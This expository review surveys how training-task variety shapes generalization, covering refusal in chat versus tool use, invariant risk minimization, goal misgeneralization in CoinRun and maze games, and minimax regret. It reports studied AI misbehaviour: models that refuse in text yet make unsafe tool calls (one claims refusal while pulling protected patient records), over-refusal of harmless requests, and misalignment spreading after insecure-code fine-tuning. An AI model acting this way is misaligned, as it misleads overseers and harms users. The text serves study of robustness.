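# How training task variety decides which behaviors a model treats as invariant

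## What it means for a trained behavior to be invariant

Companies train language models to refuse requests that would help someone do harm, and much of that training consists of conversations. The same models now also work as agents, using tools to query databases, send emails or move money. A rule against harm should hold in both settings, but often it doesn't. In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the same harmful requests in each setting. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B refused 94.1% of them in plain chat, but only 9.6% when it had the relevant tools and was told to act with them. The refusal rate fell for all eight models, though by very different amounts. For Google's Gemma-4-12B, it fell by only 15.5 percentage points.

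A behavior is *invariant* if it stays the same when features that should not matter change, such as the wording, the format, the setting or the available tools. It is *task-bound* if it appears only when the situation resembles the tasks on which the model learned it. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) defines invariance formally. Let Z be the feature that should not matter, and let X(z) be the input as it would have been if Z had taken the value z, with all else unchanged. A model f is invariant to Z if f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for every pair of values z and z′. For the requests above, Z is the presence of tools, and Llama's answers depend on it. Real models rarely satisfy the formula exactly, so in practice both terms are matters of degree.

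### Two rules that fit the same examples

Suppose every harmful request in training arrives in a chat window. A model that has learned "refuse harm" and one that has learned "refuse harm in chat" then give the same answer to every training example and get the same score on any test drawn from the same source. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure *underspecified* when it can return many different models with equally good scores on such tests. They trained image, language and medical models repeatedly, changing only arbitrary details such as the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. The copies agreed on ordinary tests but differed on tests of particular behaviors. If the data had taught the wrong lesson, every copy should have failed in the same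 way, so the disagreement suggests that the data left those behaviors undetermined.

*Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) examines small language models that learn, among other things, to turn English statements into questions. "The dog can bark" becomes "Can the dog bark?" whether the rule is to move the main clause's auxiliary verb or to move the first auxiliary. The two rules give different results only on sentences like "The dog that can bark is asleep." Every run did equally well on the ambiguous sentences, but accuracy on the sentences that distinguish the rules varied with the random seed. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) repeats the experiment with 80 seeds and shows that, for several mixes of training data, accuracy on these distinguishing sentences clusters near 0% and near 100%. Most of those runs had learned one rule or the other, but their ordinary test scores did not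 show which.

Similarly, how well refusal in chat carries over to tool use seems to vary between models. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, took the harmful requests that each of five models had refused in chat and measured how often a matched version with tools led to an unsafe tool call. Qwen3-14B and Command-R-7B refuse at similar rates in chat (75% and 67%), but 52% of the requests Qwen had refused led to an unsafe tool call, compared with 10% for Command-R. Some of that gap arises because Command-R seldom calls tools at all.

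A *proxy* is a simpler rule or goal that fits the training data as well as the intended one, or nearly as well, but differs from it elsewhere. "Refuse harm in chat" is a proxy for "refuse harm", and color can be a proxy for shape in an image classifier. A *distinguishing example* is a training case in which the intended rule and a proxy call for different behavior. The term is adapted from *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025), which studies agents in generated game levels. The paper calls a level non-distinguishing if every strategy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal. An agent that pursues the proxy as well as possible loses no reward on such a level, so adding more of these levels does not discourage the proxy.

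### Training and testing

The *training distribution* is the set of tasks and situations that developers use in training, together with how often each occurs. Frequency matters because a case that appears once in a million examples has little effect on the trained model. Developers train a language model on several distributions in turn. Pretraining uses an enormous body of text, and post-training uses a much smaller collection of tasks that developers choose by hand. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a collection inevitably differs from what users later ask for.

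*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) trains an existing model further on prompts paired with answers written by a person or another model. Training adjusts the weights to raise the probability the model gives to each token of the answer. The examples show the right response but usually not the reason for it. For example, a thousand polite refusals in English chat don't establish whether the rule behind them also applies in other languages or settings.

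In *reinforcement learning* (RL), the model writes a response or takes an action without an example to copy, a scoring procedure assigns a reward, and training makes well-rewarded behavior more likely. In a game, the reward can be the score. For chat assistants, developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of responses, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and its predictions serve as the reward. Because RL can only reward what the model does, it can't reinforce a good behavior that the model never tries.

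*Refusal* means declining to do what the user asks. Testers usually report the refusal rate, the share of responses that decline, separately for harmful and harmless requests. Refusals of harmless requests count as over-refusal. When a model has tools, its text alone doesn't show whether it refused. In one test by Gupta and colleagues, a user asked Gemma 3 27B to "quietly" pull a patient's full record without an access request. The model wrote that it could not do this, but in the same turn it called the record tool with the option for protected health information switched on. They therefore score the text and the tool calls separately.

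The usual way to test a trained model is to score it on a random part of the data held back from training. Because that part comes from the training distribution, the score cannot distinguish between two rules that agree on that distribution. *Out-of-distribution* testing uses cases that differ from everything in the training distribution in some respect that matters to the test. D'Amour and colleagues describe several ways to probe a model beyond the ordinary score. A tester can compare subgroups within the usual test set, or build a new test set from a changed source, such as photographs with added noise. A tester can also alter one feature of a single input and see whether the answer changes, which comes closest to the formula for invariance. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two kinds of failure in a new setting.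 An agent may act incompetently, or it may competently pursue the wrong goal, and only the second kind of failure points to a proxy.

### Three kinds of task variety

"More varied training" can mean at least three things, and an apprentice cook can illustrate each.

*Number of tasks* means the number of distinct tasks in training, not the number of examples of each. An apprentice who cooks forty dishes once each has done more tasks than one who cooks the same omelette forty times.

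*Coverage* is how much of the space of possible tasks the training tasks span. A larger set of tasks can have less coverage, just as forty pasta dishes cover less of cooking than ten dishes that include bread, fish, a stew and a custard.

*Decorrelation* is whether training sometimes separates the intended rule from a feature that usually accompanies it. Suppose an apprentice cook is meant to learn to take meat off the heat when it has cooked through. If every lesson uses thin cutlets, which are done at about the time they turn brown, then "take it off when it is brown" works just as well. A thick chicken leg browns long before it is safe to eat, so a lesson with one shows the apprentice that the two rules differ, which more lessons with cutlets would not.

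Work on image classifiers supports the distinction between coverage and decorrelation. *OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) measures two ways test data can differ from training data: *diversity shift*, where some features occur in only one of the two sets, and *correlation shift*, where the same features occur in both but go with different labels. Most of the special training methods it compares beat plain training on at most one of the two shifts. Training on a large number of tasks is not enough by itself either. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on an endless variety of program-generated game levels, but the agents still learned proxies, and the researchers concluded that "diversity of a different sort is needed".

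One kind of variety can partly substitute for another, though. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) separately varies the size of the vocabulary in the training prompts and how strongly each token is tied to one role in the pattern. Models trained on 100 tokens, each always in the same role, failed when the test reversed the roles. Models trained on larger vocabularies passed no matter how strongly tokens were tied to roles. A plausible reason is that, as the vocabulary grows, memorizing a role for each token becomes harder than learning the rule.

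### A worked example with two rules

A small calculation shows why distinguishing examples matter so much. It compares a broad rule, "refuse harm", with a narrow one, "refuse harm when asked in English chat". If the narrow rule starts out a hundred times as plausible, the odds of the broad rule to the narrow one are 1 to 100. By Bayes' rule, each new example multiplies these odds by the probability of the example's answer under the broad rule divided by its probability under the narrow rule.

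Suppose each rule gives the answer it predicts a probability of 0.9. For a harmful request in English chat, both rules predict a refusal, so the ratio is 0.9/0.9 = 1, and any number of such examples leaves the odds at 1 to 100. Now suppose the request comes in French or through a tool, and the example again shows a refusal. The broad rule gives that refusal a probability of 0.9, while the narrow rule predicts compliance and gives the refusal only 0.1, so the ratio is 9. After k distinguishing examples, the odds are 9ᵏ to 100.

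| Distinguishing examples | Odds, broad to narrow | Probability of the broad rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 100 | 1% |
| 1 | 9 to 100 | 8% |
| 2 | 81 to 100 | 45% |
| 3 | 729 to 100 | 88% |

A stronger prior against the broad rule takes only a few more examples to overcome. At starting odds of 1 to 10,000, five examples are enough to put the broad rule ahead. Vague rules require more examples. If each rule predicts its own answer with probability 0.6, the ratio drops to 1.5, and it takes twelve examples to overcome the original odds.

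The examples also have to distinguish between the rules being compared. A third possible rule is "refuse harm in any chat, whatever the language". French chat examples count against the English-only rule, but they support "any chat" and "everywhere" equally. Even a million translated conversations wouldn't change the relative odds of those two rules, because only examples outside chat can distinguish them.

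Real models show roughly the same tipping pattern. In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned versions of RoBERTa, an early language model, to sort sentences into two classes. In the training data, a grammatical criterion (such as whether the main verb ends in "-ing") always agreed with a superficial one (such as whether the sentence contains "the"). They then replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the data with sentences in which the two criteria disagreed. Models pretrained on a billion words switched to the grammatical criterion between 0.1% and 0.3%. Models pretrained on 10 or 100 million words switched between 0.3% and 1%. The publicly released RoBERTa, pretrained on about 30 billion words, sometimes chose the grammatical criterion without any such sentences.

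In the calculation, pretraining had changed the prior odds. The calculation takes those odds as given, but it is hard to foresee how earlier training will set them. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, pretrained 278 small models on statements about the positions of cities, varying only the seed. All reached nearly the same pretraining loss, the usual measure of progress. After fine-tuning on a new geometric task within two separate regions, their best accuracy across the regions ranged from 7% to 50%. The preference can also flip within a single pretraining run. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, gave models a prompt of solved sums whose answers happened to run 1, 2, 3, followed by a sum whose answer did not continue the sequence. On the same examples, one saved version of OLMo3-32B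 did the arithmetic 81% of the time, a slightly later one 0%, and the next 81.7%.

Model size also matters. OLMo3-7B copied the pattern more often than the 32B model. In the grammar experiments of *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, three-layer models clustered around 70% on the separating sentences, while most six-layer models scored 100% and a few scored 0%.

Optimization, the process that adjusts the weights, also departs from Bayes' rule. Barzdukas and colleagues analyze an idealized model that mixes several fixed behaviors, with RL changing only how often each appears. The score that sets behavior i's share grows at the rate wᵢ(rᵢ − r̄), where wᵢ is its current share, rᵢ its average reward and r̄ the average reward over the whole mixture. If two behaviors earn the same top reward, the more common one's score grows faster as long as the mixture still contains a worse behavior.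 On this account, RL on English chat would push the 1-to-100 odds further toward the narrow rule. Training can also favor a shortcut when the model is able to represent the right rule, as Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue for step-by-step reasoning in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*.

### When invariance is unwanted

A model can apply a rule too broadly as well as too narrowly. When Gupta and colleagues artificially strengthened the internal signal that separates harmful from harmless prompts in Llama-3.1-70B, the model refused 24% of harmless chat requests, up from 1%. Bad behavior can also spread beyond the context in which it was trained. Fine-tuning on insecure code made some of Wen and colleagues' OLMo3 checkpoints more misaligned in conversations unrelated to code.

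Veitch and colleagues say the analyst must judge which features ought to be irrelevant. They give the example of a film's genre, which may or may not be a fair clue to how much a reviewer liked it. Whether a model refuses a request should not depend on whether tools are present, but it often should depend on authorization. Some of the tools in Gupta and colleagues' tests require an approval ticket, and a call without one counts as a violation. A model that refused every call to these tools would be invariant to the ticket, but it would also refuse staff who have one.

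## Colored digits: which differences between environments teach a rule

In the grammar experiments of Warstadt and colleagues, whenever the two criteria gave different labels for a sentence, the grammatical one was correct. Real data often doesn't favor the intended rule so consistently, and the proxy may fit it better. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) presents a small test of that situation built from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits.

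In their version, called Colored MNIST, the model sees a red or green digit and labels it 0 or 1. The correct label starts as 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and as 1 for the digits 5 to 9. The researchers then flip a quarter of the labels at random, so the digit's shape predicts the final label only 75% of the time. They add color last, based on the final label. The color matches the label, with red for 1 and green for 0, in 90% of the images in one training set and 80% in another, but in only 10% of the test images. Each set is an *environment*, meaning the same task under different conditions.

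They compared ordinary training, which pools all the examples and minimizes the average error, with a new method, invariant risk minimization (IRM).

| Method | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on gray images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible rule that ignores color | 75% | 75% |

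### Why more digits would not have helped

If the two training environments are equally large, color matches the label in 85% of the pooled images and shape matches it in 75%. A model can use both, but when they conflict it can follow only one. Color is right and shape wrong in 0.85 × 0.25 = 21.25% of the images, while shape is right and color wrong in 0.15 × 0.75 = 11.25%. Color is therefore right in about 65% of the conflicts, so the most accurate rule always predicts the label from color. That rule is 85% accurate in training and 10% accurate in the test. Ten times as many digits from the same environments would leave these proportions unchanged.

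These conflicts make up nearly a third of the training images. They are distinguishing examples, but unlike those in the refusal calculation, most of them have labels that match the proxy, color. Adding more of the same kind would only give the model more evidence for using color.

Shape agrees with the label 75% of the time, so when color and shape disagree, color is right more often if its average agreement with the label is above 75%. If the two training environments had 90% and 10% agreement instead, the average would be 50%, color would carry no information about the label in the pooled data, and ordinary training would be enough to learn shape. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) in effect ran this experiment in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* by holding out each environment in turn. After training on the 90% and 10% environments, the ordinary model scored 73.2% on the 80% environment,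 where following color would have scored 80%. After training on the 90% and 80% environments, it scored 10.0% on the 10% environment.

The balance doesn't have to be perfect. Alongside a 90% environment, an equally large second one would need color agreement below 60%. Alternatively, the developer could keep the original two environments and add images from the reversed one until they made up a little over 13% of the total. (The same question arises for goals in reinforcement learning, where it becomes how often a proxy must fail during training.)

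Other experiments show that models rely more on color as its correlation with the label grows. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulates a similar task in which the color correlation reverses at test time. As color's agreement with the label in training rises from 50% to 98%, the test accuracy of an ordinarily trained model falls to 14%, while a predictor given only shape stays near 85%. *Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts* (2025) reports the effect in systems that locate buses and trucks in images. When the correlation between color and vehicle type rises from 0.75 to 0.9, accuracy on trucks rises by 4.2%, but the detection score for trucks on an unbiased test set falls by 21%.

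### What IRM asks for

Pooling the data throws away the information about which environment each image came from. In Colored MNIST that information is useful, because color agrees with the label 90% of the time in one training environment and 80% in the other, while shape agrees 75% of the time in both. Arjovsky and colleagues give the example of a classifier for cows and camels. If cows stand on grass in 80% of the pictures from one country and 90% of those from another, the variation is a sign that grass is not part of what makes an animal a cow.

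IRM turns this idea into a constraint. Let Φ be a function that extracts features from the input, w a classifier that uses those features, and Rᵉ the average error, or *risk*, in environment e. The objective is:

minimize Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ) over Φ and w, subject to w ∈ argmin over w̄ of Rᵉ(w̄∘Φ) for every training environment e.

The method looks for features for which the same classifier is optimal in every environment. Among the solutions that meet this condition, it picks the one with the lowest total error.

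Color fails the condition because the best prediction from color differs between the two environments. If the labels are +1 and −1 and the error is squared, the best prediction is the average label among images with the same features. For red images, this average is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 in the first environment and 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 in the second. For shape, the average is 0.5 in both. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, analyzed a version of the task with one bit for shape and one for color. Only two predictors satisfy the full condition in that version, one that uses shape alone and a useless one that always outputs zero.

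The full problem is hard to solve, since checking the constraint requires finding the best classifier for every candidate set of features. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore trained with an approximation, IRMv1, which minimizes

Σₑ [Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · (slope of Rᵉ(w·Φ) at w = 1)²].

Here Φ outputs the prediction itself, and w is a single number that multiplies it. If the slope is not zero, scaling all the predictions up or down would reduce the error in that environment, so the current predictor is not the best one there. The constant λ sets how much a nonzero slope counts relative to the ordinary error.

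The link to causation comes from treating environments as interventions, which change how some variables arise but leave the rest of the system alone. In one of the paper's examples, X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂, with random noise added at each step, and the noise in X₁ and Y has a variance of 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. Predicting Y from its cause X₁ gives a coefficient of 1 in both environments, but predicting it from its effect X₂ gives 0.95 in the first and 0.98 in the second. If someone sets X₂ to a million, any rule that relies on it fails badly, while the rule based on X₁ still works. More generally, if interventions can change anything except the average response of Y to its direct causes, a predictor that stays optimal under all of them uses only those causes. Colored MNIST is structured the same way, since the digit determines the label, apart from noise, and the label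 determines the color.

The useful differences between environments therefore depend on the training objective. Another objective is to choose the rule with the lowest error in its worst environment. The table compares the three objectives when shape predicts the correct label 75% of the time and the environments are the same size.

| Color's agreement with the label | Ordinary training follows | Lowest worst-case error | Exact IRM follows |
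|---|---|---|---|
| 85% and 85% | color | color | color |
| 90% and 80% | color | color | shape |
| 90% and 70% | color | shape | shape |
| 90% and 10% | shape | shape | shape |

Ordinary training needs the average to fall below 75%, while the worst-case criterion needs only one environment below that level. For exact IRM, any difference between environments is enough in principle, but shape's agreement also varies slightly from sample to sample. To imitate this noise, Kamath and colleagues took three environments from which a strict form of IRM could learn shape and shifted the percentages by half a point or less. The method then learned a useless predictor that always outputs zero.

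### How many environments are enough

Colored MNIST has one misleading feature, but photographs may have hundreds. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, studied a model in which some features keep a fixed relation to the label while others, the misleading ones, vary with the environment. When the input is a linear mixture of these features, IRM recovers the right predictor if there are more environments (E) than dimensions of misleading features (dₑ). If E ≤ dₑ, the best solution to the IRM objective relies on misleading features. Ten misleading dimensions would therefore require at least eleven environments. The result assumes unlimited examples from each environment, so more examples can't make up for missing environments.

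Misleading features can compensate for one another. Suppose grass is a strong clue to cows in the first environment and a weak one in the second, and fences are the opposite. Each clue varies, but their sum may be equally reliable in both environments, so it passes IRM's test. A third environment in which both clues are weak would make the sum fail. Each environment adds one equation that the weights on the misleading features must satisfy, and the equations generally have a solution until they outnumber the weights.

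The result is worse for nonlinear models. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that matches the ideal one on almost all the training data and uses the misleading features elsewhere. Its IRM penalty is close to zero, yet it is wrong on almost every case in a sufficiently distant environment where the misleading correlations reverse. The proof shows that the objective fails to rule out this predictor, but it doesn't show that training would find it. Ruling it out requires training environments that roughly cover the space of possible ones, and they argue that ordinary training should then do about as well.

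Adding environments doesn't always fix IRMv1, the practical version of IRM, either. Kamath and colleagues give a case in which shape agrees with the label 90% of the time, while color agrees 80% of the time in one environment and 75% in the other. When color's relationship to the label reverses in the test, the solution that fully satisfies the IRMv1 penalty has a squared error of 0.38, compared with 0.28 for ordinary training and 0.18 for exact IRM. All three follow shape when the cues conflict, but color affects the IRMv1 solution's confidence too much. Neural networks trained with IRMv1 and with ordinary training performed about equally on this case. Adding environments helps IRMv1 only if color's average agreement with the label, which also decides the outcome for ordinary training, is between 29% and 71%.

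*How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (Dwork, Hu and Shao, 2025) gives a more recent theory of how many environments a learner needs when they are drawn at random from some source. It assumes only that some available rule does reasonably well in all of them. The number needed is proportional, up to logarithmic factors, to the problem's *domain shattering dimension*, which is the size of the largest set of environments that the rules can "shatter". The rules shatter a set if, for every way of dividing it into two groups, some rule has low error throughout one group and high error throughout the other. The dimension is at most a constant times d log(1/α), where d is the VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a class of rules is, and α is the gap between the low and high error levels.

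This bound is more encouraging than the linear result for IRM, but its guarantee is weaker, covering most new environments from the same source. If that source produced only environments with 80% to 90% color agreement, the guarantee would not extend to one with 10%.

### Comparisons on other datasets

IRM's success on Colored MNIST also depended on how the researchers chose its settings, such as λ. According to Kamath and colleagues, the original researchers picked the settings with the highest minimum accuracy across the training and test environments. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tuned IRM on data from the reversed test environment, it scored 65.2% there, against 30.0% for ordinary training tuned in the same way. When they tuned it on held-out images from the training environments instead, IRM scored only 10.1% there. Models that follow color are more accurate on those held-out images,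 so a developer who uses them to select a model will discard the ones that learned shape.

For the full comparison, the researchers trained 45,900 networks across nine methods and seven image datasets. When they chose settings using held-out data from the training environments, ordinary training averaged 67.0% accuracy in unseen environments, IRM 66.0% and the best method 67.2%. They credit the strong result for ordinary training to a larger network, careful tuning and data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images, for example with random color changes).

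Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021) tested 19 methods with over 85,000 models in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* and were somewhat more optimistic. Pretraining and augmentation often brought large gains, though methods designed for new environments added little and no method was best everywhere. When the training data contained a misleading correlation, the most consistent method used a generative model to redraw images with a different value of the irrelevant attribute, in effect creating examples that broke the correlation. Augmentation still requires judging what is irrelevant. Random color changes were essential on two datasets of simple objects but reduced accuracy on images of cells.

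Recent comparisons have not shown a clear advantage over ordinary training. In *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026), no alternative objective significantly beat ordinary training overall in either of two test settings. *A Controlled Evaluation of Curvature Inspired Scalar Feature Scaling for Domain Generalization* (2026) tests a newer method that scored between 0.8 and 3.0 percentage points below ordinary training on four image benchmarks, although with so few datasets the difference was not statistically significant. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) credits Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's result with focusing the field on rigorous evaluation.

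*Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning* (2025) applies the IRM penalty to unlearning, which trains a language model to lose particular knowledge. The method treats a later fine-tuning task as an environment, so that further training is less likely to bring the knowledge back. A single unrelated dataset may be enough for this.

Much of the recent improvement on image benchmarks comes from pretraining on web-scale data. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) divided the test images by how well pretraining had taught the model to handle them. Recent methods excelled on the images that pretraining had covered well, but every method tested struggled on the rest. Broad pretraining also did not remove the problem of misleading cues. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) introduced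 a set of questions built around such cues, and the best vision-language model of the time answered only 37.9% of them correctly.

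## CoinRun and cheese mazes: how often the proxy must fail in training

In Colored MNIST, noise in the labels made the proxy more accurate than the intended rule, so ordinary training favored color. Games can avoid this problem with a score that is always correct. No proxy can then beat the intended goal, and an agent that follows a proxy loses points whenever the two require different actions. The open question is how often this must happen before training corrects the agent.

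Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game, in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2019). The character starts at the far left of a level and a coin lies at the far right, with monsters and other obstacles in between. Touching an obstacle ends the level. The coin is the only source of reward. A program builds each level from a random seed, so the supply of levels is practically unlimited.

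The researchers trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and one agent on an unlimited supply, then tested them on new levels from the same program. Every agent had the same amount of practice, 256 million time steps, so only the number of distinct levels varied. These are the results for the better of the two main network designs:

| Training levels | Training levels solved | New levels solved |
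|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4% | 66.6% |
| 500 | 99.2% | 80.3% |
| 1,000 | 97.7% | 84.8% |
| 4,000 | 97.7% | 95.9% |
| 16,000 | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| Unlimited | 98.1% | 98.3% |

The agent largely memorized what to do when it trained on 100 levels, but it learned to play when it trained on thousands. Other games required more levels. In a maze game, agents reached 99% on new mazes only after training on about 128,000.

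In all of these CoinRun levels, though, including the test levels, the coin is at the far right, so an agent that learned "get to the right-hand end" would score as well as one that learned "get the coin".

### Moving the coin

Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 CoinRun levels with the coin always at the end, then moved it to a random spot that the agent could reach. The agents still dodged obstacles well, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. The training levels varied enough for the agents to learn to handle obstacles in general, but not enough for them to learn that the coin was the goal.

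The researchers call this competent pursuit of the wrong goal *goal misgeneralization*. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) distinguish it from *specification gaming*, where the developer rewards the wrong thing. In CoinRun the reward was right, since reaching the wall never earned anything by itself.

Langosco and colleagues make the definition of goal misgeneralization precise by comparing two explanations of an agent's path. Either the agent is heading for a goal, or it has fixed reactions to whatever is directly ahead. If the first explanation makes the path more probable and the reward is still low, the case counts as goal misgeneralization. They tried this on artificial paths in a small grid. A path to the place where the goal used to be had a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed, compared with 7% for a path that wandered at random until it met a memorized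 route. The calculation is impractical in large environments, where researchers have to judge from behavior.

Judging an agent by its behavior requires a baseline, because an agent that ignores the coin will still run into it by accident. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023, *CoinRun*) repeated the experiment, and their agent collected the moved coin in 59.1% of levels, slightly more than the 55.5% achieved by a script that only moves and jumps to the right. Shah and colleagues instead made the coin invisible, and their agent earned almost as much reward as when the coin was visible.

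The levels also didn't determine which proxy an agent would learn. The agents of Langosco and colleagues have two parts, an *actor* that chooses actions and a *critic* that predicts future reward. The critic gave the highest value to positions just in front of the end wall, whether or not a coin was visible. When the researchers made the wall passable, the actor ran through it all 114 times it got there. This suggests that the critic had learned something like valuing being at the wall, while the actor had learned something like moving right.

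### How much the coin has to move

Langosco and colleagues then placed the coin at random in some of the training levels. Doing this in only 2% of levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization, and higher percentages reduced it further. In a set of 100,000 levels, 2% is about 2,000.

Shah and colleagues replicated the failure with a different training algorithm and a pool of almost 100 million levels. They then varied the coin's position during training. Agents trained with coins spread evenly over the rightmost 20% of the level later collected coins placed anywhere. Four fifths of the level still never contained a coin during training, but the coin was no longer always at the end.

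Varying the training tasks helped less in a maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues. They trained a mouse to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner, and when they moved the cheese, the mouse went to the corner anyway. They then let the cheese appear anywhere within a square region around the corner and gradually enlarged the region. The mouse got better at finding cheese in random places, but it kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

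The layout of the games may explain the difference. In CoinRun the screen follows the character from left to right, so "run right and take the coin when it appears" works wherever the coin is. An agent can learn this rule from levels where the coin is near the end. In a maze, "go to the upper right and look for the cheese there" works on every training level but fails when the cheese is in the lower left. Training data that separates the goal from one proxy can still fit a slightly better proxy, as the French chat examples did for the refusal rule.

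In another maze, none of the training levels separated colour from shape. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, excluding those where it had to cross the red line to get there. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) later found that an agent heading for a yellow line stepped on an invisible object about 20% of the time, so some of the other 11% of choices may have been accidents too. Choosing the gem is a mistake if the designer meant "line" but not if the designer meant "yellow", and the training levels were consistent with both.

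### Proxies that cost little in training

A proxy can survive when training contains evidence against it. In Langosco and colleagues' Keys and Chests game, the agent earns reward for opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so picking up every key was a good strategy. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

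Shah and colleagues built a grid game in which apples earn a point, collisions with monsters lose one, and a shield destroys a monster on contact. They trained one agent on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present. In 200-step test episodes, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept choosing shields over apples. In training it had received reward for apples and none for shields, but always preferring shields had reduced its reward only slightly. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which included stretches without monsters, behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200-step episodes.

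### When a good training score permits the proxy

Abdel Sadek and colleagues turn this into a theory. They call a level *C-distinguishing* if some strategy that maximizes the proxy reward earns a true reward more than C below the maximum. Such levels make up a share α of training levels and a share β of deployment levels. Goal misgeneralization is most likely when α is close to 0 and does the most damage when β is close to 1.

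In the cheese maze, a mouse should find cheese, and the proxy is "go to the top left corner". If the cheese is in that corner, the level is non-distinguishing. If the cheese is elsewhere and the mouse can reach it, the level is distinguishing. If walls cut the cheese off, every strategy earns zero, so the mouse can't learn from the level which goal is right.

Training seldom finds the best policy (rule for choosing actions). Let ε be the largest allowed gap between the trained policy's average reward and the best possible average, with the total reward in a level scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The first theorem is about standard RL, which maximizes average reward over a fixed distribution of levels.

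**Theorem 1.** If α ≤ ε, there is a policy that comes within ε of the best possible training reward and is optimal for the proxy in deployment, but whose true reward in deployment is more than βC below the best possible.

The proof constructs a policy that follows the proxy everywhere. This policy loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average loss in training is at most α, which is within the tolerance. In deployment, it loses more than C on a share β of the levels.

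Suppose 1% of training levels are distinguishing, training stops once the policy scores within 2% of the optimum, and following the proxy loses more than 80% of the maximum reward on each distinguishing level. A policy that follows the proxy scores at most 1% below the best training score, so training may end with this policy. If every level in deployment is distinguishing, the same policy loses more than 80% of the maximum reward.

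The theorem shows that such a policy is possible, but not that training will find it. That depends on which rules the network learns most easily, which the theory doesn't cover. An α above ε doesn't guarantee safety either. If following the proxy loses at most half the reward on a distinguishing level, the average training loss is at most α/2, and the same argument works until α reaches 2ε. The less reward a proxy loses on these levels, the more of them are needed to remove it.

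### Judging a policy by its worst levels

The second theorem replaces the average with a worst case. The *regret* of a policy π on a level θ is the reward it misses there compared with the best policy for that level:

G(π; θ) = max over π′ of V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ),

where V is the expected true reward. For a distribution of levels, regret is the average of this quantity. *Minimax expected regret* means choosing the policy whose regret is smallest when an adversary picks the distribution of levels that makes it largest.

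**Theorem 2.** Any policy within ε of the minimax expected regret is within ε of the best true reward in deployment, for every α.

If the agent can see the whole level, a single policy could play every level perfectly, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε on every distribution of levels, including the one in deployment. In the example, the policy that follows the proxy has a worst-case regret of more than 0.8, far above the tolerance of 0.02, so this objective rules it out. If the adversary is only approximately optimal, the guarantee weakens by the amount the adversary falls short of optimal.

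The converse also holds. Any policy within ε of the best reward under every distribution over the levels that the designer can generate must be an approximate minimax-regret policy.

The adversary needs to select levels for high regret, not just low reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried an adversary that selects the levels where the agent scores worst. In the cheese-in-the-corner game, the cheese was unreachable in around 80% of the mazes it stored, compared with about 18% in the ordinary supply. Agents trained this way played badly even on ordinary levels. An unsolvable maze has zero regret because no policy could have done better, so an adversary with accurate regret values would not favor it.

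The guarantee is weaker when the agent sees only part of the level. If two mazes look the same at the start but require opposite turns, no policy can have zero regret on both. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward et al., 2024) shows that the adversary can keep choosing such levels because they have the highest regret, even though training cannot reduce it. The agent then stops improving on other levels. The paper proposes a refined objective under which learning continues.

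### Thresholds in three games

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the theory in three games on a 13-by-13 grid. Their baseline was *domain randomization*, which draws training levels at random from a fixed distribution. They varied α from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and also tested 0% and 100% for comparison.

| Game | Proxy | Distinguishing levels that plain randomization needed |
|---|---|---|
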